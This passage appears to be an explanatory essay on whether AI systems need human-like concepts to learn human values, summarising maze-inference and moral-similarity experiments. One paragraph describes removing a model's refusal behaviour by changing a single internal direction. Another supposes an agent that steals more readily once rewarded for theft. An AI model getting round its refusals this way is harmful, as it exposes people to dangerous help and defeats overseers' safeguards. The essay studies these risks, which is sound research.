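D measures how much Alice's picture differs from reality. For each place and each possible move, the observer adds up the differences between the real and imagined probabilities of every result, and D is the largest of these sums. Alice is certain she would stay outside if she tried the door, but in reality she would certainly get in. Her probabilities for staying outside and getting in are each off by 1, so D is 2, its highest possible value.

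If R_max is 1 and γ is 0.9, the limit is 90 × D. A small mismatch of 0.1 gives a limit of 9, and Alice's mistake about the door gives 180. But with these values, future rewards must total between −10 and 10, so the real gap can't exceed 20. Rane and colleagues call the bound tight, yet for a complete mistake about one door it is too high to exclude any possible gap. The bound shows that the possible damage grows with the mismatch, the size of the rewards and the weight given to the future, but not that any damage occurs.

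### Mazes with hidden shortcuts

To find out whether it does, the researchers simulated walkers in three small mazes, or gridworlds. Each maze had a pink goal, a yellow goal and several square blocks. Some blocks contained lighter squares, called notches, that a walker could pass through. Each walker either understood the notches or treated every block as solid, and preferred either the pink goal or the yellow one, which made four types of walker.

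Two programs inferred from each walker's path which goal the walker preferred. One of them also inferred whether the walker understood the notches. The programs did about equally well on walkers who understood the notches. The hard case was a walker who preferred pink but didn't understand the notches, because this walker could reach the pink goal in only one of the three mazes. The program that allowed for misunderstanding still inferred a preference for pink, but the other inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow.

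The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked them which goal each walker preferred and whether the walker knew about the notches.

| Walker | People who inferred the right preference |
|---|---|
| Understood notches, preferred pink | 99% |
| Understood notches, preferred yellow | 98% |
| Didn't understand notches, preferred yellow | 98% |
| Didn't understand notches, preferred pink | 70% |

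Most people got even the hard case right. Their answers correlated at 0.970 with those of the program that inferred both things and at 0.757 with those of the simpler program. Each correlation rests on only four points, one for each type of walker, so the exact figures mean little.

The instructions also told participants that notches are hard to see, and that a walker who overlooked them might think a goal was out of reach. The study shows that most people can use this explanation when someone suggests it, but not that they would think of it themselves. The researchers gave the successful program similar help by telling it what a walker might misunderstand. They acknowledge that real situations have countless features, and that a simple list of possible misunderstandings would not be enough.

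The successful program keeps the correct map of the maze and separately models what the walker believes. A machine that shared Alice's mistake could easily explain her behaviour, but it could never tell her that the building was unlocked. So in this experiment, the machine has to understand a person's concepts, but it doesn't have to organise the world the way the person does.

### Learning values from similarities

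Wynn and colleagues studied similarity structures directly, but used written descriptions of actions instead of images. They asked whether a system that judges similarity as people do learns someone's values faster and does less harm while learning. For example, if a household robot steals some sweets and its owner objects, the robot should infer that it must not steal money either, without trying it first.

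The agents in the study predict the score of a new action from the scores of actions they already know:

ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

Here y is the list of known scores, K is the table of similarities among the known actions, and K* contains their similarities to the new one. The formula treats these similarities as covariances, which state how strongly one action's score should influence the prediction for another. If there are two known actions, both equally similar to the new one, it simplifies to

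ŷ = c(y₁ + y₂) / (v + k)

where c is the covariance between the new action and each known one, k is the covariance between the two known actions, and v is the variance of each.

Suppose an agent knows two thefts, each of which people score −3 on a scale from −3 to 3. The variance is 1 and the covariance between the thefts is 0.5. The new action is a third theft.

| Agent | Similarity of the new theft to the known ones | Calculation | Predicted score |
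|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like similarities | 0.6 | 0.6 × (−6) / 1.5 | −2.4 |
| Different similarities | 0.2 | 0.2 × (−6) / 1.5 | −0.8 |

The second agent has received the same feedback but learned less from it. If the only alternative to the theft is a mildly rude action with a known score of −1.5, the second agent will choose the theft, while the first will choose the rude action.

The prediction is also more sensitive to c than to k. Reducing c by 0.4, from 0.6 to 0.2, changes the prediction by 1.6, while reducing k by the same amount, from 0.5 to 0.1, changes it by about 0.9. Wynn and colleagues show, under simplifying assumptions, that an agent loses more by misjudging how new actions relate to known ones than by misjudging how the known ones relate to each other.

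### The experiment with 50 actions

The researchers adapted 50 short descriptions of actions from an existing collection of ethical judgments, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, refusing to pay a taxi driver and buying a cup of coffee. Twenty people rated how ethical each action was, from 0 to 100. Another 200 people rated how similar pairs of actions were, giving more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs.

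Each agent took its similarities from a language model. The models' similarities were not very human-like, with rank correlations between 0.06 and 0.40 with the human ratings. The experiment had two phases:

1. While learning, the agent made 1,000 choices. Each time, it chose one of ten actions drawn from a set of 25, then received a score close to the average human rating.
2. In the test, it chose among the other 25 actions and learned nothing more.

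The researchers counted a choice as harmful if people had rated the action below 50. They ran the experiment 100 times for each language model and correlated the results with how human-like the model's similarities were.

| Phase | Correlation with average rating of chosen actions | Correlation with number of harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| While learning | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| New actions | 0.63 | −0.69 |

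Agents with more human-like similarities did clearly better on new actions. The evidence that they learn more safely is weaker, because they made slightly more harmful choices while learning. Wynn and colleagues explain that these agents chose more actions rated just below 50 but far fewer rated close to 0. If so, they caused less serious harm, but the conclusion depends on how one measures harm. The same thing happened with ratings of compassion, integrity and loyalty, three of the nine other qualities tested.

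More human-like similarities did not significantly help the agents with new actions when the agents had to learn how difficult people found each action. The researchers suspect that perceived difficulty varies too much from person to person.

A control experiment compared the human similarity ratings with similarities based only on each description's length in characters. The agents learned either people's moral ratings or a meaningless score also based on length.

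| Source of similarities | What the agent had to learn | Bad choices while learning | Bad choices on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Morality | 38 | 18 |
| Length | Morality | 594 | 438 |
| People | Length | 72 | 476 |
| Length | Length | 31 | 531 |

Human similarities were much better than similarities based on length for learning moral ratings. They were worse for learning about length, except on new actions, where both did badly. Human-like similarity therefore helps when the task depends on distinctions that people make, but there is no reason to expect it to help with everything.

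In another test, the researchers gradually moved each language model's similarities towards the human ratings, and every agent improved. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of different models, which could differ in other ways. In simulations with invented moral scores, once the researchers had corrupted an agent's similarities enough, it did worse than a standard method that learns about every action separately, without using similarities.

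It is not entirely clear what the human similarity ratings measure. People may find stealing similar to refusing to pay a taxi driver partly because both are wrong, in which case the ratings would already contain some of the moral judgments that the agent had to learn. For vision models, judgments about photographs of lizards and limes probably contain much less information about what people value. The raters were also all English-speaking internet users from the United States, and the study averaged their answers, so it shows little about learning one person's values.

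### Human concepts in the service of other goals

The formula works equally well for bad values. Suppose someone rewards theft, scoring the two known thefts +3 instead of −3. The agent with human-like similarities predicts +2.4 for the third theft, while the other agent predicts +0.8. The first agent's prediction is closer to what the user wants, so it is more likely to steal. Like the robot that hides both the phone and the battery, it does more harm because its categories are human-like.

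Language models show that a system can acquire human-like concepts before anyone trains it to have good goals. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) derived representations of objects from large language models and used them to sort the THINGS objects into categories. With 48 examples, accuracy was about 92 percent. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models also separate moral concepts, such as care and fairness, much as people do, and that they learn to do so during pretraining, when a model mainly learns to predict text. Since people write about both cruelty and kindness, a model must represent both to predict text well, but it doesn't have to prefer either.

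A system's behaviour may also depend on a small part of its representations. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) cites a finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a language model's internal space controls whether it refuses requests. Changing that one direction out of thousands could make a model comply with dangerous requests it would otherwise refuse. The change might hardly affect a table of similarities, so a researcher who compared only the tables could easily miss it.

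Judging actions as people do does not prove that a model shares their concepts either. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared the grounds on which people and language models base ethical judgments. In one task, they judged how an excuse related to a duty. People most often called the excuse irrelevant (37.9 percent), while the leading models most often called it morally wrong (57.0 percent). The models seemed to react to how bad the whole situation was rather than to whether the excuse was relevant to the duty. On everyday morality, people and models both cited harm most often but differed on the less common grounds. Such differences could lead to different decisions when the excuse matters.

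### Is concept alignment really a prerequisite?

A system can't pursue a goal if it can't represent what the goal is about. Muttenthaler and colleagues give the example of a coffee-making robot in their survey. The robot has to represent whatever its user cares about, such as the brand of coffee, the angle of the cup and the cup's distance from obstacles. If it has no information about the angle, no amount of feedback will teach it to keep the cup upright.

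However, this argument is about information, not similarity. The recycling robot could represent a battery as very similar to a can and still have enough information to tell them apart. A new readout could then separate them, just as fitting weights to human judgments revealed information that SimCLR-L's own distances didn't reflect. Human-like distances let a system learn the difference from fewer examples, but it can learn without them if it gets enough feedback.

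People also cooperate with others whose concepts differ greatly from their own. Parents share juice fairly with children who don't yet understand volume. A guide dog leads its owner safely through traffic, although it presumably groups the things in the street differently. Cooperation works in these cases because both sides distinguish the few things the task depends on.

Wynn and colleagues provide some evidence for the doubters. They also had nine language models choose among the actions directly, with a list of earlier choices and scores to learn from. Most models averaged less than one harmful choice, and the worst averaged about three. Yet GPT-4's and GPT-4o's ratings of how similar the actions were correlated with people's at only about 0.40 and 0.36. Models can thus do very well on a test of human values even when their similarity judgments are fairly unlike people's.

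This doesn't entirely refute the claim. The task was so easy for these models that it could hardly distinguish between them, and the researchers attribute the high scores to the models' extensive training on human preferences. Models with more human-like similarities still did slightly better (a correlation of 0.10 with the average score). The researchers call representational alignment "helpful (although not sufficient)", which is weaker than calling it a prerequisite.

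More alignment may not always be better, either. The survey describes a U-shaped relationship between alignment and learning from a few examples, reported in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*. Models whose representations were very much or very little like people's learned new tasks well, while those in between did worse. A small increase in alignment could therefore make a model worse at this kind of learning at first.

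Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, objects to the aim itself, and argues that people with different pictures of the world notice different risks and errors, a benefit that would disappear if a machine made everyone's picture the same. Takahashi proposes that AI systems should translate between different pictures and show what each translation leaves out. The paper is theoretical, but the successful program in the maze experiment works roughly this way, since it keeps its own map and represents the walker's separately.

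The word "prerequisite" also suggests that developers should align concepts before values. Even the maze program doesn't follow that order, because it infers the walker's beliefs and preferences together, and each helps to explain the other. *BIRD*, a method presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, trains a model to copy the structure of another model's representations. Combining it with training on people's preferences improved safety training in language models. The structure came from another model rather than people, but the result suggests that work on representations can support work on values without coming first.

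Rane and colleagues used only three mazes with one possible misunderstanding, and Wynn and colleagues used only 50 written actions. Neither group tested whether giving a vision model more human-like representations of images makes a system that uses it better at pursuing human goals. One test would be to build two waste-sorting robots, one with an ordinary vision model and one with the same model after AligNet training, and give both the same feedback from the operators on a few hundred items. If human-like representations help, the robot with the AligNet-trained model should make fewer dangerous mistakes on items that neither has seen. If the robots did equally well, the operators' feedback would have been enough without human-like representations.
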